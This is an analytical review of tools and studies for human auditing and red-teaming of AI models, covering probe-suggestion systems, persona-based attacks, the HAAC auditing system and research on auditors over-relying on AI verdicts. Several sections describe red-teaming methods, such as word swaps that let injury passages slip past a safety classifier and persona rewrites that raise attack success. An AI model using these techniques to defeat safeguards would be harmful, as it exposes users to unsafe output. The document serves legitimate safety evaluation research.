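It is also unclear whether the extra criteria led to more important findings. Almost all participants commented on the quality of the pictures, such as distorted faces or floating dishes. One person's first report, written with the basic version, discussed racial diversity. Their report with the scene graph added that the picnic blankets lacked variety in colour, and their report with the full version added that all the pictures showed the scene from the front. These two additions widen the audit but don't describe harms.

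Many participants noticed that the AI had labelled pictures wrongly, but only about half of them tried to correct the labels, and many ended up trusting the wrong results. These errors are serious because every bar chart depends on the labels. If the AI labels anyone with long hair as a woman, the chart may show a bias that comes from the labelling model rather than the image model. An auditor has to look at the pictures to see this.

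One expert auditor relied mainly on looking at the pictures and called this "super effective", but said they would probably have just followed the AI's guidance if they hadn't tried the basic version first. If others are like this, the fixed order may have made the versions with AI suggestions look better than they would in practice, because everyone had already spent 15 minutes working without the suggestions.

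### When less effort means better auditing

Reducing effort helps when the software takes over work that doesn't need the auditor's judgement, such as counting pictures or remembering what an earlier answer said. A participant in the GROVE experiments complained that the list made people scroll and remember what they had read 20 lines before. The diagram largely removed that work when people were judging variety, and they became more accurate. IndieLabel saves auditors from rating thousands of comments, but they still read the comments that support their conclusions.

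A low workload score is more worrying when people have more to examine. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw either one answer from a language model or many. Their NASA-TLX workload scores were not significantly higher with many answers. The researchers argue that anyone who properly engaged with all the answers must have worked harder. Participants may not have done so, or the extra effort may have been too small to detect.

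Vipera's AI suggestions raise the same doubt, since people had more pictures in front of them and reported less mental demand. People also skip checks when an AI does the writing. Auditors in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without edits.

A single overall NASA-TLX score can also be misleading. *Investigating the Task Load* cites a warning that it may obscure the separate causes of workload. In *Vipera*, for example, the scene graph seemed to add time pressure while AI suggestions reduced mental demand, and these effects could cancel out in an average. *Vipera* rightly reports the items separately. Reporting workload alongside the share of wrong labels that auditors caught would help even more.

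An auditor can also check a summary by inspecting a random sample of the labelled pictures. If the AI mislabels one picture in ten, an auditor who inspects 20 has an 88% chance of seeing at least one mistake (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88), and can then decide whether to correct the labels or ignore the summary. The check takes some effort, so a tool that requires it may get a worse workload score than one that doesn't, even if its users' findings are more reliable.

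## Using AI to suggest what to test

Summarizing a thousand outputs doesn't help much if nobody has thought of the prompt that would reveal the problem. Auditors run out of ideas, especially in long sessions. *Exploring Empty Spaces* (Yeh, Ren and colleagues, 2024) quotes a professional red-teamer who said that after a while "the creativity just does not flow".

Other auditors have plenty of ideas, but the ideas are too similar. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Beyond Testers' Biases* that testers often find one problem and then search close to it, and neglect most of what a model could get wrong. Telling people to vary their ideas probably won't help much. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a paper on innovation in general, concludes that such instructions are largely ineffective once a person has settled on a line of thought. Several research teams have therefore tried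 having an AI model suggest what to test.

### The suggest-and-select loop

Most of these tools work in roughly the same way. The auditor gives a helper language model a few probes, or describes what they want to test, and the helper suggests more probes. The auditor discards the poor suggestions, edits others and tries the remaining probes on the target model. Probes that reveal a failure then serve as examples for the next round. The same model can be both helper and target.

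Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot gives worse advice about pensions to people who make spelling mistakes. The AI helper might propose misspelt questions about mortgages, tax and sick pay. This saves the auditor from writing them, but somebody still has to decide when to test something else. An auditor who accepts every suggestion will keep testing the effect of spelling mistakes and won't find other problems.

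### Suggested questions for crowdworkers

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tested AI-suggested questions with 1,931 crowdworkers. Each worker read a short Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text. The target model answered questions by picking out words from the passage. In most versions of the task, workers earned a bonus for each valid question the model got wrong. Other workers checked that the questions were valid. In some versions, a helper model suggested questions, which workers could accept, edit or reject.

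The table covers the versions in which workers earned the bonus.

| Help given | Median time per question | Questions the model got wrong | Time per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 seconds | 1.9% | 81 minutes |
| Suggested questions (9 versions) | 54–72 seconds | 2.3–6.3% | 21–58 minutes |
| Suggested questions and answers (6 versions) | 39–58 seconds | 2.9–9.5% | 11–37 minutes |

Suggestions raised the failure rate in all 15 versions. In six of the nine versions that offered only suggested questions, people spent slightly longer on each question than they did without help. They found more failures because the questions were harder for the model, not because they worked faster.

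A tool can also speed people up without helping them find failures. When workers were not trying to beat the model, one kind of suggestion cut the median time per question from 57 seconds to about 38, but the failure rate stayed at 0.6%.

The software had usually already tested the suggestions that produced the most failures. It put its generated questions to the target model and offered workers the ones the model answered worst. This is efficient, but it leaves workers little to do except check that each question is fair and correct it if necessary.

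Questions that caused more failures were not always more useful. The model failed on 4.0% of questions from workers who had these pre-tested suggestions but were not trying to beat it, about twice the rate for workers who tried to beat it unaided. But when Bartolo and colleagues trained new models on each group's questions, the models trained on the unaided group's questions did better on all five test sets. The unaided workers seem to have covered something that the suggestions missed.

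### Suggested words for contractors

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) timed how long paid contractors took to find a failure in a classifier meant to block story endings in which someone gets hurt. To do so, a contractor had to write a passage that described or implied an injury but that the classifier rated as safe. The tool highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements, starting with the one that would lower the score most.

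Contractors took 20 minutes on average to find a failure without the tool and 13 minutes with it. The researchers then retrained the classifier on earlier failures, which made new ones harder to find, and the averages rose to 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. The tool cut the average time by more than a third both before and after retraining, but the experiment was fairly small, and the 44-minute average could plausibly be anything from 31 to 67 minutes.

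However, contractors tended to find borderline cases, particularly with the retrained classifier. Ziegler and colleagues found much clearer failures with the same tool, partly because they searched differently. A list of words sorted by score may encourage people to make small changes until a passage only just gets past the classifier. If so, the time per failure overstates the tool's value, because a passage that hints at an injury matters less than one that plainly describes it. The tool also needs access to the classifier's internal calculations, which a member of the public testing a commercial chatbot does not have.

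### Supporting the auditor's own theory

In both projects, auditors had little control over which changes the software offered. AdaTest, which Microsoft researchers published in 2022, had a similar weakness. It suggested variations on the auditor's earlier probes, but the auditor could not specify what kind.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* describes an improved version, AdaTest++, in which auditors can ask for probes in their own words. The researchers watched six experts on algorithmic harm at work, then wrote five fill-in-the-blank templates based on what the experts did. One expert had noticed that a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive. The expert guessed that the classifier misses bad news at the end of a sentence that starts with good news. With one of the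 templates, an auditor can describe that pattern and have the helper write sentences that follow it about other events, such as promotions, birthdays and holidays. Other templates ask for sentences in a particular style, variations on chosen probes, or a list of topics the auditor might have missed.

Six practitioners from a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three looked for bias in a sentiment classifier, and three looked for false answers from a system built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The table gives the average number of failures each person found.

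| Where the probe came from | Sentiment classifier | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor wrote it | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Variations on earlier probes | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Requests using the new templates | 10.1 | 7.3 |

The templates produced about 37% of the failures in both tasks, so people found them usable. However, the study had no group without the templates, so it cannot show that people find more failures with them. People found 0.83 failures a minute overall, within the range of 0.6 to 2 from earlier tests of AdaTest, although those tests used an easier task.

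At first, participants testing the question-answering system mostly relied on their own experience. One saw a children's maths book nearby and began with sums. Later, participants took more ideas from suggestions that produced unexpected answers. While looking for something else, one participant noticed that the system sometimes answered a question by repeating it.

Helping people test their own theories also makes it easier for them to look only for confirmation. One participant asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but not for comparable sentences without bias, so the results couldn't show whether the mere mention of Mormons caused the failure. Two others ignored the sums the system got right. A template asking for tests the system should pass if the theory is correct would be a sensible addition.

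Some participants also had a theory but could not turn it into a request. "I just don't know how to phrase it," said one. All six had used language models before, so this may be a bigger obstacle for auditors who never have.

The figures from these three projects are out of date because the target models were much weaker than current chatbots, and most did a single narrow job. An auditor today should not expect a failure every minute or so. Bartolo and colleagues trained their helper on existing sets of questions, while a modern helper can follow a request in plain English. But it may refuse to write a harmful probe, as happened to six of the 18 red-teamers Yeh and colleagues studied.

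### Suggesting topics

A helper can also suggest a topic and leave the auditor to work out how to test it. Yang and colleagues built Weaver for this purpose. The auditor enters a starting topic, and a language model answers standard questions about it, such as what types of it exist and what motivates it. The software arranges the answers in a tree and initially shows ten, selected to be relevant but different from one another. For "online toxicity", one suggestion is spreading misinformation.

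The researchers asked 20 graduate students to test how well ChatGPT could identify a text's position on feminism and on climate change. Each student tested one subject with Weaver and the other without it. With Weaver, they identified 58% more topics worth testing, and the topics were more varied. But they found about 11 failures in 25 minutes with or without Weaver.

Yang and colleagues expect Weaver to help people find more failures in longer sessions, when people without it would run out of topics. That is plausible, but the sessions were too short to show it. Part of the increase in topics may also be trivial, since selecting a topic from a tree takes less effort than thinking of one.

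The researchers also checked Weaver's trees against topics that people or existing documents had already identified for four tasks. The trees covered 91% of them. The missing topics were either very specific or combined two ideas, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries. A tester can combine two branches by hand, but only after realising that the combination matters. Harms to people who belong to two groups at once could easily be missing too, because they also combine two ideas.

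### Writing probes from personas

A persona is a written description of a type of person, such as a user or an attacker. Designers have long used personas to keep different users in mind. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses personas to vary probes.

Their software starts with a harmful request from a standard collection. A language model rewrites it as the person described in the persona might make it, adding that person's vocabulary, circumstances and motives. For example, a blunt request to justify paying women less might become a question from a shop owner worried about the wage bill. The target model replies, and a language model judges whether the reply is unsafe.

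The software can use one persona throughout or generate new ones. When it generates a new persona, it scores that persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well each suits the request, and keeps the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it keeps the new persona, which helps it avoid reusing the same one.

#### Automated results

The researchers compared several versions on six target models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The version without personas already varied its probes by risk type and attack style. The attack success rate is the share of probes judged to have made the target model fail.

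| Personas | Average attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| One fixed expert attacker (two tested) | 21% and 26% | 0.55 and 0.58 |
| One fixed everyday user (two tested) | 14% and 13% | 0.57 and 0.63 |
| Generated expert attackers | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated everyday users | 16.0% | 0.67 |

Generated expert personas gave the best combination, clearly raising success and slightly raising diversity. Fixed expert personas also raised success, but their probes were more alike. This fits an argument in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) that a persona can itself make a language model's ideas repetitive.

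Deng, Jha and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives make attacks more successful, while details of everyday life make them more varied. This is still a guess, because the expert and everyday personas also differed in many other ways.

The diversity score is a rather weak measure of coverage because it depends on how often probes repeat the same words. Ten versions of one request could score well if each used different vocabulary, even though they would all test for the same failure. The success rates also depend on GPT-4o, which wrote the new probes, judged the replies, and was one of the models tested. A sample of human judgements would make the results more convincing.

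#### Eleven practitioners

The researchers then built an interface in which people write their own personas and edit the resulting probes. Eleven practitioners who test generative AI for a living tried it. They spent about ten minutes changing prompts by hand, ten using preset categories of risk and attack, and thirty using the persona tool.

All but one participant used themselves as a persona at some point, typically mentioning hobbies and background. Their invented characters had more professional skills. Everyone was surprised by some of the probes that came from their own descriptions, and several used the tool's further suggestions to prompt their own thinking. One compared the process to asking an AI model for cocktail ideas without having to follow the recipes.

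People who edited the suggested probes more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng, Jha and colleagues conclude that refining a probe is more productive than writing another persona. This seems sensible, but the two correlations may largely reflect the same thing, since anyone who spent the session writing personas had less time to edit. The paper also reports in one place that the participant who wrote the most personas had no successful attacks, but describes a successful one by the same person elsewhere. With only 11 participants, this inconsistency could matter a good deal.

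Every participant used personas last, after practising for 20 minutes and seeing examples of attack styles, so the study does not show that personas work better than the other two methods.

#### Would personas help novices?

Writing a persona requires no technical vocabulary, so it seems likely to suit novices. A pharmacist, for example, could describe a worried customer more convincingly than most red-teamers could. Editing probably suits novices less. The practitioners knew from experience what kinds of changes were worth trying and could ignore poor suggestions, whereas a novice may give up after the first refusal or trust the software's suggestions over their own judgment.

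One practitioner observed that most of the probes sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than one of its members. Novices who belong to the group might notice this more readily than a specialist would, but other novices may take the caricature as accurate.

Most other evidence on these tools also comes from people with relevant training. The main exception is Bartolo and colleagues' study of crowdworkers, who were looking for wrong answers to factual questions. Their success does not show that suggestions would help novices recognise a subtle stereotype.

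### Finding gaps in a collection of probes

Many organisations already have hundreds of test prompts and want to know what is missing. Yeh and colleagues built Amplio to help them find the gaps. It represents each prompt as a list of 768 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists, and plots the prompts as points on a two-dimensional map. An empty area suggests a kind of prompt that the collection lacks.

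To fill a gap, the user picks a nearby prompt and changes it in one of three ways:

- **Add or remove a concept.** The user might add "farming" to a question about tax. The software adjusts the numbers and turns them back into a sentence.
- **Blend two prompts.** If *s* and *e* are the two lists of numbers, the software calculates *s* + α(*e* − *s*). A value of α near 0 gives a sentence close to the first prompt, and a value near 1 gives one close to the second.
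- **Ask a language model for a variation.** The user writes an instruction or chooses a suggested one, such as a change of tone.

Yeh and colleagues gave 18 professional red-teamers at Apple a collection of 1,000 prompts and about eight minutes with each method. The red-teamers generated 1,218 new prompts in total, and different people filled different parts of the map. They rated the tool 4.67 out of 5 for ease of use.

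Fourteen of the 18 ranked the language model as the most useful method, although some found its sentences repetitive. Adding concepts produced some odd results, including a question about surveillance that mentioned people's knees. Blending sometimes just put two unrelated questions side by side.

On average, each participant generated 68 prompts and deleted only about three, but this does not mean the rest were good. One participant judged only 20% to 50% of the sentences from the concept and blending methods to be relevant. The researchers did not test the new prompts on a target model, so the study does not show whether filling the gaps would have revealed any failures.

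An empty area on the map may not be worth filling, since it could lie between two subjects that nobody would mention together. A subject entirely missing from the collection may not show up as an obvious gap, because the software draws the map from the existing prompts. An auditor with relevant experience might notice the omission without a map.

### What each kind of suggestion leaves to the auditor

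| Suggestion | What the auditor still has to work out | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A finished probe | Whether the test is fair and whether the output is a failure | The auditor accepts more of the same |
| A topic | What could go wrong and how to test for it | A longer list of topics but no more failures |
| A probe written from the auditor's persona | Who the person is, what they want and whether the probe sounds like them | A caricature |
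| A gap in a collection | Whether the gap matters and what belongs in it | Irrelevant prompts that fill empty space |

Finished probes save the most effort, so they suit auditors who have found a failure and want to know how far it extends. Topics and personas are probably better for people who have useful knowledge but don't know where to start, because they let people use more of what they know. The criteria Vipera suggests for examining pictures are closer to topics than to finished probes.

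With all four, if everyone uses the same helper, each person may test more topics while the panel as a whole tests fewer. This drawback is hard to see in a study of individuals. Suppose there are 100 topics worth testing and each of 20 auditors picks five at random. Together they would cover about 64 on average (100 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 64). If they instead used a helper that led each of them to test eight topics, all drawn from the same 30, the panel could cover at most 30.

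Research on product ideas suggests that using AI to suggest tests could make them less diverse. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that people working without AI support produced the most diverse ideas. Repeatedly asking a language model to make ideas bolder made them much less diverse, because many ended up with similar features.

The auditing studies are somewhat encouraging because people who steer an AI helper in different directions get different suggestions. The six AdaTest++ users created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped. But suggestions can anchor people, as examples do. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* reports that suggestions broadened individual auditors' searches but could also narrow what people tried next.

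An organiser could reduce the problem by giving auditors different starting suggestions, much as WeAudit varies its examples. Holding back all suggestions until people have tried their own ideas would also make sense. The AdaTest++ users who had no list of topics worked roughly in that order without anyone telling them to. However, none of these studies compared early suggestions with late ones.

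## Dividing the work between auditor and AI

After thinking of a probe, an auditor still has to judge the output and write up the finding, and an AI model can attempt both tasks. In September 2026, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, eBay and other institutions described Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), a system that gives auditors AI help at several stages. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* reports how students and practitioners used it.

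### Which jobs go to the AI

The researchers based HAAC on the six activities in WeAudit. They kept four of these (exploring, inspecting, reflecting and reporting) and replaced the other two, discussing and verifying, with grouping the reports and deciding which failures matter, both of which happen after the audits. HAAC therefore has no step in which a second auditor checks a finding.

Over four months, the researchers held 15 meetings with three practitioners who had audited AI systems in e-commerce. They then sorted the auditing activities into three categories: automated, assisted and reserved. An AI agent, meaning a language model with instructions for one job, does the automated work, and nobody has to review each result. In assisted work, an agent makes a proposal and a person decides. People do the reserved work without an agent's help.

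| Activity | Category | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Assisted | The Scenario Generator proposes probes, and the auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Inspect | Reserved | The auditor reads the reply and decides whether to continue |
| Reflect | Assisted | The Detector flags possible failures, and the auditor confirms or dismisses them |
| Report | Assisted | The Report Generator writes a draft, and the auditor edits and submits it |
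| Synthesise | Automated | The Synthesizer groups the reports from many audits |
| Review | Reserved | Practitioners decide which failures need action |

The researchers describe this as one reasonable division of the work, and accept that others are possible.

### A shopping assistant under audit

The researchers built HAAC to test a shopping assistant, a chatbot that recommends products. The assistant's mistakes can cost customers money or put them in danger.

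An auditor first describes a shopper and a product, and chooses which of eight types of failure to look for, such as safety, bias or invented facts. The Scenario Generator returns three probes, each with a sentence on what it might reveal. In one of the researchers' examples, the auditor sends a probe in which a shopper whose mother can't afford her medication asks which supplements could manage the mother's blood sugar instead.

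Suppose the assistant recommends a herbal supplement and says it helps older adults manage their blood sugar and blood pressure. The auditor reads the reply without help and decides whether to ask another question or end the conversation.

After the conversation ends, the Detector reads all of it. It decides whether there was a failure, picks one of the eight types, identifies the relevant reply and rates the risk from low to critical. Here it would flag a safety failure, because the assistant implied a medical benefit without evidence. The auditor can reject this assessment.

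The Report Generator then drafts three or four sentences on what the assistant did, the type of failure and what the assistant should have done. It uses the Detector's verdict as well as the conversation, so a mistake by the Detector can end up in the report unless the auditor corrects it.

Finally, the finding appears on a dashboard, where practitioners can sort the audits by attack strategy, failure type or product category and open the conversations behind the totals. The dashboard also includes unsuccessful probes, so practitioners can tell five failures in six attempts from five in a hundred. It shows both judgements if the auditor and the Detector disagreed.

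An auditor can complete all of this without contributing much. The system will even suggest the shopper, the product and the type of failure.

### The experiment with 71 students

In February 2026, the researchers tested HAAC with 71 students from one university course. Most had never done red-teaming, although 30 of them studied computer science or AI. Each student looked for failures for 12 minutes with HAAC and for 12 minutes with a version that had no AI help. About half started with each version. Most probes were single messages, because the researchers improved support for longer conversations only after the test.

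| | Without AI help | With HAAC |
|---|---|---|
| Probes sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful probes | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Students with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Failure types tested per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with HAAC, six had a lower one, and the other 35 had no success with either version. The students spent a total of 852 minutes on each version, averaging one success every 77 minutes without HAAC and one every 17 minutes with it. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large (p < 0.001). The figures for individuals are much less reliable, because most students sent only three to five probes with HAAC, and 20 of the 32 who succeeded with it did so only once.

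With HAAC, students tried 32% more strategies and 24% more product categories, but they also sent 25% more probes, so much of the added variety may come from making more attempts. The small increase in failure types was not statistically significant.

Without AI help, the students as a group had already tried every strategy and failure type on the researchers' lists, so HAAC did not add any new categories. It did get more people to try each one, raising the median number of students per strategy from 10 to about 21. This is useful if several people need to try a strategy before one of them succeeds. These figures would not include any harm that does not fit the lists.

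#### Anchoring on the suggestions

Twenty-one of the students never sent a probe from the Scenario Generator, 33 sent only its probes, and 17 mixed its probes with their own. In a survey afterwards, 24 students said the generator had led them to attacks they might not have thought of, while 10 said their own probes were more creative or effective.

Six students described anchoring. One tried a few suggestions and then began to write probes in a similar style. Another thought that seeing examples early on "might have constrained my thought process". A third found the suggestions very helpful when short of ideas, but less so once they had a clear idea of their own. These accounts are another reason to hold suggestions back until an auditor asks for them.

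The 33 students who sent only AI-written probes are a bigger worry for anyone who recruits auditors for their lived experience. Those students may have used what they knew to choose between suggested probes, but they wrote none of their own.

### Better probes or more lenient verdicts?

The researchers counted a probe as successful if the student concluded that the assistant had failed. Students using HAAC saw the Detector's verdict before deciding. Their higher success rate could therefore mean that they sent better probes, that the Detector pointed out failures they would have missed, or that it led them to report harmless replies as failures. The researchers acknowledge that the success rate cannot separate these effects.

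The probes that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time with HAAC (17 of 132), compared with 4.4% without AI help. AI-written probes succeeded 19.1% of the time (34 of 178). If students had sent only their own probes and these had still succeeded at 12.9%, about 70% of the overall increase from 4.4% to 16.5% would have remained ((12.9 − 4.4) / (16.5 − 4.4) ≈ 0.70).

The researchers think students may have learned from the suggestions, and one student said that writing probes became easier after a while. But the Detector judged these conversations too, so more lenient verdicts would produce the same pattern. If students learned to write better probes, those who used HAAC first should have done better in their unaided session than those who started without help. The paper does not report this comparison, which would partly test whether students learned.

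Another problem is that the researchers used a language model to extract the verdicts. GPT-5.2 read each student's comments and final report and decided whether the student thought the attack had succeeded. With HAAC, most of the final reports were unedited AI drafts, so in those cases the "student's conclusion" may be little more than one AI model's interpretation of another's text.

The researchers recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which version the student used. The conversations already exist, so this would not require a new experiment.

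#### The numbers that do not fit

The Detector flagged a failure on 275 of the 310 turns with HAAC (a turn is one probe and its reply), and students recorded the same category of failure on 264 of these. Students rated 133 of the 310 turns as high or critical in severity, but only 51 probes counted as successes. So for at least 213 unsuccessful probes (264 − 51), the student and the Detector recorded the same category of failure. Students rated at least 82 unsuccessful probes (133 − 51) as high or critical.

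The severity ratings and the reports would still be unexplained if students used the category to record what they were testing for, whether or not the assistant failed. Students left 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. Only 35 turns had no flag, so at least 125 of the reports must cover a flagged turn, and at least 115 of those were unedited. If these drafts repeated the Detector's verdict, there should be at least 115 successes.

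The paper does not make clear whether the drafts often contradicted the Detector, a flag did not always mean a failure, or GPT-5.2 misread many of the reports. The true success rate with HAAC could therefore be well above or below 14.2%, and the comparison with unaided auditing is less reliable than its p-value suggests.

### Accepting the AI's verdicts and drafts

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Agreement alone is therefore not over-reliance. If the Detector had been right about all 264 turns on which students chose its category, the students would have been right to agree.

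Nobody has established how many of the Detector's flags were correct, but there is reason to doubt them. The Detector flagged 89% of turns, while unaided students reported success with 4% of their probes to the same assistant. The probes were different, but it is unlikely that both figures are close to the truth. Some students complained that the Detector flagged harmless replies, although others said it caught safety failures they would have missed. Students also gave the same severity rating as the Detector on 222 of the 275 flagged turns.

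The unedited drafts are easier to excuse, because the students had 12 minutes and a tidy draft may not need changes. The median report was 52 words long with HAAC and 16 without, so practitioners probably got more detail. But one student said of the session with AI help, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". A practitioner can mistake a longer report for a more carefully considered one.

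#### Evidence from labelling

A larger experiment shows how strongly people can follow an AI's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme, for instance as showing mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. When people worked without help, the labels that counted included 40% of those GPT-4 suggested for the main set of quotations. This rose to 81% to 87% when people saw the suggestions first. Seeing the suggestions also made people more confident, but no faster.

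One label, for people who base decisions on data, was applied to four quotations without suggestions and to 19 with them. Suggestions could similarly distort an organisation's counts of how common each type of failure is.

GPT-4 also appeared to improve when the researchers scored it against people who had seen its suggestions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. For the same reason, the students' 96% agreement with HAAC's Detector is not evidence that the Detector is accurate. Showing the same verdict to five auditors and counting how many agree would not help much either.

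Labelling was a matter of interpretation, so Schroeder and colleagues cannot say whether the suggestions made the labels worse. People might have recognised good suggestions that they would not have thought of themselves. But the experiment makes it hard to treat a person's approval of an AI verdict as an independent judgement.

#### Detection and leniency

It is possible to measure whether people have become better judges or just more willing to say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection theory, which works from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is how often people say yes when the answer is yes, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is how often they say yes when it is no. The theory combines them into two measures:

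- sensitivity, d′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)
- criterion, c = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two cases apart, and the criterion is how much evidence a person requires before saying yes. When someone becomes more lenient, their criterion falls and they have more hits but also more false alarms, while their sensitivity can stay the same.

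In the experiment, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. People given recommendations by an AI that was right 70% of the time had a lower criterion than people working alone, meaning they were more inclined to say the theme was present. The difference was 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the design. Their sensitivity and overall accuracy were no better. People who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation had roughly the same criterion as those without AI.

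If HAAC's students reacted the same way, they would have reported more failures without getting better at recognising them. To find out, researchers would need to know which replies really were failures and include enough harmless replies to measure false alarms.

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. The evidence is thin, since their participants were members of the public and "expertise" meant knowledge relevant to word puzzles. The experiment did not test professional red-teamers, though it would be unwise to assume they are immune.

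### Making auditors decide first

One remedy is cognitive forcing. In auditing, the obvious version would hide the Detector's verdict until the auditor has recorded their own.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two others with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the forcing designs, people either decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

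The table shows what happened when the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

| | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown straight away | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing clearly helped, but people still did much worse than those who never saw the AI's mistake. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no good evidence that deciding first works better than waiting or clicking a button. Across the whole task, including the replacement, forcing did not significantly reduce how often people followed wrong advice.

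Across all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Presumably they also rejected some correct advice. How much forcing helps therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong, and it would suit a Detector that flags nearly everything.

The type of question people have to answer may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing before deciding whether to accept its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing cognitive load, but participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful. Asking both kinds did not add to the benefit and may have reduced it.

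For HAAC, recording a first verdict before the Detector comments on a conversation would also help with measurement, because researchers could compare these verdicts between students with and without AI help. This would not entirely remove the Detector's influence. In the word puzzles, people who got recommendations, alone or with explanations, became more lenient as the experiment went on. Similarly, an auditor who has seen ten flags may be quicker to report the eleventh reply, even before the Detector has judged it.

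### Offering evidence instead of verdicts

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, one of the two researchers behind the word puzzle experiment, proposes a more thorough change, which he calls evaluative AI. The person chooses a hypothesis to examine and asks the system for evidence for and against it. The system may also help rule out unlikely options, but it does not necessarily recommend one.

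In an audit, the hypothesis might be that the shopping assistant made an unsafe medical claim. An evaluative Detector could quote the sentence about blood pressure, show what the product's label says, and find the shop's rule on health claims. If the assistant had told the shopper to see a doctor, the Detector could point that out too. The auditor would then decide whether the assistant's response was a failure.

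#### When evidence helps

The most relevant test comes from Google DeepMind, because its participants judged AI output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether AI-written sentences were accurate. A second AI researched each sentence, and ten groups of about 72 people saw different parts of its work. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the second AI was least sure of its verdict.

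| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Seeing only the evidence helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Seeing the AI's verdict with its reasoning helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong. Another group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, which neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored them.

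By a later round, the same pool of people had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. An organisation with a regular panel of auditors should therefore retest its AI help as the auditors gain experience.

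*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar contrast. People who saw relevant passages from a document relied less on an AI's answer than those who had only the document, while people who saw an AI explanation relied on the answer more and missed more of the AI's errors. However, the people who saw passages tended to rely on the AI too little. An auditor who did the same could dismiss real failures that the Detector had found.

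*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a compromise in which people saw the AI's two most likely answers. On difficult questions, this raised accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Even so, people who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

#### When people do not use it

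*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) is less encouraging. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, given facts such as their age and education. One group could click to see evidence for and against. The other participants saw a recommendation, the evidence, both or neither.

He scored the estimates by their average squared error, so lower is better and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. The group that could request evidence had the worst average, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people working alone and 0.173 for those given only a recommendation. These differences were not statistically significant, so the result does not show that evaluative AI did harm, but there was no sign of improvement either.

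Only 63% of people in that group looked at both sides of the evidence for all four strangers. People with any kind of AI help also mentioned fewer of the personal facts when explaining their decisions. They seem to have left some of the thinking to the system even when it gave no answer.

Kornowicz describes an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues with the opposite result. People sorted houses into price bands, and giving them evidence for several options improved their decisions without slowing them down. That system showed some of its evidence automatically, which may be why people used it, and an auditing tool should probably do the same.

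Evidence also helps auditors judge some failures more than others. They can check a claim about a supplement against its label, but they have no similar document for deciding whether a story is demeaning. In that case, an AI could offer a comparison, such as the same story about a different group. None of these experiments tested evaluative AI in a red-teaming session, and the natural next study would test a version of HAAC without verdicts.

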